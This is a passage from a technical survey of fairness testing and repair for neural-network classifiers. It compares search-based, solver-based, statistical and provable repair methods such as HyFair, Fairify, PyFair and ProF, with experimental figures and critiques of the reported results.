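On average over the five datasets, retraining on generated instances halved the number of discriminatory instances GRFT found, and flipping cut it by 98%. On COMPAS, retraining on generated instances more than doubled the number. These counts come from guided search, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but flipping did better on all five datasets, usually by a factor of ten or more. Every other tool also found fewer instances on average in the flipped networks.

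This is likely because flipping corrects the network at every real record, while generated instances correct it only in the regions the search reached. A local search produces thousands of near-copies from a few regions.

Quan and colleagues report that their loss reduced the count by a further 60.5% compared with flipping. The credit data dominates that average. The further reduction was only 16% on that dataset, but between 84% and 96% on the other four. The loss lowered average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for flipping. Flipping lowered accuracy most on the credit data, from 76.2% to 71.2%, while the loss lowered it to 74.4%.

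The repairs worked less well when *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* tested them on other networks. Flipping reduced the share of discriminatory real records by 61% on average, and the output-difference loss reduced it by 71%. The loss also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average, and by more than ten points for age on COMPAS. In these experiments, each method had only 100 records to repair and up to 500 more to preserve accuracy, which probably explains much of the difference. The loss may need a large part of the training data to work well.

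Retraining can also make the most severe discrimination worse. Like DICE, HyFair counts the distinct groups of outcomes that a person's record can produce. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, retraining on HyFair's instances lowered the share of discriminatory inputs in 12 of 18 networks and raised it in the other six. The largest number of groups for any one record rose in six networks, fell in four and stayed the same in eight. In one census network, the average number of inputs that reached the maximum rose from 9 to 1,255.

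Adding rules to the original network worked better. HyFair fits a decision tree to the regions where the network is most erratic and uses the tree's rules to withhold decisions there. In one census network, this reduced the discriminatory instances from 1,662 to 7. The paper does not report how many people would receive no decision from the system, and somebody would still have to decide their cases.

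A developer can reduce the count of discriminatory inputs to zero by removing the protected attribute from the network's inputs, but correlated features can still carry information about that attribute. In a census network that *FairLint-DL* examined, race had almost no direct importance (0.010, compared with 0.891 for education), yet the lowest rate of favorable decisions for any racial group was only 0.564 times the highest.

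### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no discriminatory instances because it checked the wrong inputs. This happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments on a small credit network. Their solver-based search checked 1,500 real records over 52,218 seconds and found nothing. PyFair, their full method, started from a single input, ran 2,091 solver queries and also found nothing. But Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool by Biswas and Rajan, had found a discriminatory pair in the same network.

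Fairify splits the input space into regions and removes neurons that have no effect there, which makes the solver's problems smaller. It found discriminatory pairs in 19 of Huang and colleagues' 25 networks. Their own record-by-record search found pairs in 23, including five networks that Fairify missed. The comparison isn't equal, because Fairify was limited to 1,800 seconds and some of the other runs took more than ten hours.

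PyFair can vary all the inputs and several protected attributes together. It found violations in 15 of the 17 networks tested this way, though one network took 11 hours. It also found violations in the census networks retrained with ADF and EIDIG, after four to seven hours each. The violations in the retrained networks are not very surprising, because 1.00% to 2.61% of sampled records were discriminatory. At a rate of 1%, 300 random records have a 95% chance of including at least one such record.

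If a solver checks every case without finding a discriminatory pair, it proves that the mathematical model of the network has none, although rounding in the real program could still cause one. In practice this works only for very small networks. In the test described earlier, with the protected inputs disconnected, PyFair took 40 seconds to confirm that one credit network was fair and 1,798 seconds to confirm another, just under the 1,800-second limit, even though the answer was obvious from the weights.

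### HyFair and its random walk

HyFair combines a solver with random search. It describes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit with the weighted sum a, HyFair writes

a = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

and adds a variable that is either 0 or 1 and forces x or s to be zero. For a = −3 this gives x = 0 and s = 3, and x is the unit's output. The solver then looks for the largest difference between the outputs of the two copies. If that maximum is at most 0.05, the network counts as fair. In the worst case, each extra unit doubles the number of combinations of zeros and ones. The networks in the experiments had between 10 and 318 neurons.

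*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* compared the HyFair solver with Fairify on 20 networks. HyFair found more violations in 17. In one census network, it found 18.6 violations on average, compared with Fairify's 0.6, and found the first after 2.7 seconds instead of 75.

The paper also reports that HyFair certified two bank networks as fair, but this conflicts with its own results. In one of those networks, Fairify found an average of 8.4 violations per run, with outputs that fell into about five groups and so must differ by more than 0.05. Either the certificate is wrong or the solver only ran out of time. As printed, the program compares the highest class score from each copy of the network, so it would find no difference between two inputs given opposite labels with equal confidence. This would matter only for networks with more than one output.

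Once the solver has found a violation, HyFair searches from there for the input with the largest number of distinct outcomes. It uses simulated annealing, which always accepts a better candidate and accepts a worse one with probability e^(−d/T), where d is the loss in quality and T is a temperature. At T = 1, for example, a candidate with two fewer groups has a 13.5% chance of being accepted. The control is a random walk, which accepts every randomly chosen neighbor.

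Simulated annealing reached more groups than the random walk in six of 18 networks, by at most one group, and tied with it in 11. The paper counts all 17 results as a clear win. The random walk had the higher share of discriminatory inputs in 16 networks. Most of the benefit seems to come from the starting points, which both searches got from the solver. This agrees with the tabular experiments in which better seeds mattered more than a better local search.

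The solver slows the two searches, which got through only about 200 to 11,300 candidates in four hours, depending on the network.

### Estimating the worst case

A statistical approach falls between a search and a proof. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* mentions a 2025 method by Monjezi and colleagues that applies extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to the gap in output that a protected attribute causes. The method generates random test cases, collects those with the largest gaps and uses them to model the worst case.

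The theory makes this possible because the upper tails of many distributions have a similar shape. For gaps above a high threshold t, a standard approximation is

P(gap > t + y | gap > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. If ξ is negative, the gap has an upper limit of t − σ/ξ. With t = 0.3, σ = 0.05 and ξ = −0.25, the estimated limit is 0.5, even if the largest gap in the sample was only 0.45.

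Such an estimate takes much less computation than a solver and does not depend on the network's size in the same way. However, it applies only to the distribution that the test cases come from, and it assumes that the tail continues smoothly. It would miss a small pocket of inputs with much larger gaps if no test case reached that pocket.

### Repair with a guarantee

ProF, the tool in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (May 2026), changes the network until it can prove that each record in a set chosen by the developer (100 records in the experiments) gets the same label whatever its protected values. For each record, ProF computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer, across all versions of the record with different protected values. Training then narrows these ranges. Finally, a solver looks for the smallest change to the last layer that keeps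 each record's entire output range on one side of zero.

Simple ranges for each neuron are too wide. In the paper's example, a protected input x₁ runs from 0 to 8 and another input x₂ from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, so each can reach 14, and the output is 1 minus a tenth of each neuron's value. The true minimum output is −0.6, but simple ranges give −1.8 because they allow both neurons to be 14 at once, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. ProF therefore keeps each neuron's bounds as formulas in terms of the inputs, which lets the solver make smaller changes to the network.

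Before repair, 9.2% of the chosen records were discriminatory on average. ProF reduced this to zero in every case, while the other repairs left between 2.8% and 3.6%. ProF's guarantee covers only the chosen records, but the share of discriminatory instances also fell from 10.56% to 0.43% among all real records and from 4.79% to 0.33% among random inputs. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and a repair took 18 seconds on average.

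Search tools still found discriminatory inputs in many of the repaired networks. They found 84% to 95% fewer on average, but for race on the census data GRFT found 74% as many as before the repair. With two protected attributes at once, 1.85% of real records remained discriminatory.

ProF should scale better than full verification because its solver needs one yes-or-no variable per chosen record instead of one per neuron. The problem can still grow exponentially with the number of records, so ProF can protect a few hundred chosen records but is unlikely to provide a proof for a whole population.

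### Testing inside a code editor

*FairLint-DL* (September 2026) is a Visual Studio Code extension that brings the white-box methods to developers who would not run research code. The developer right-clicks on a data file and chooses the label and the protected attributes, and the extension trains a small network of about 4,000 parameters. It then searches for discriminatory inputs by following gradients and adding random noise around the best result, and ranks the neurons that contribute most to the discrimination. An analysis takes about 12 seconds, plus 77 seconds for the first training run.

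Apart from the flawed measure described earlier, the main limitation is that the extension tests its own network, not the developer's. This means it can warn the developer before they have built anything, but the two networks may have different decision boundaries. The developer would have to run the discriminatory inputs on the finished network to check that they are discriminatory there too.
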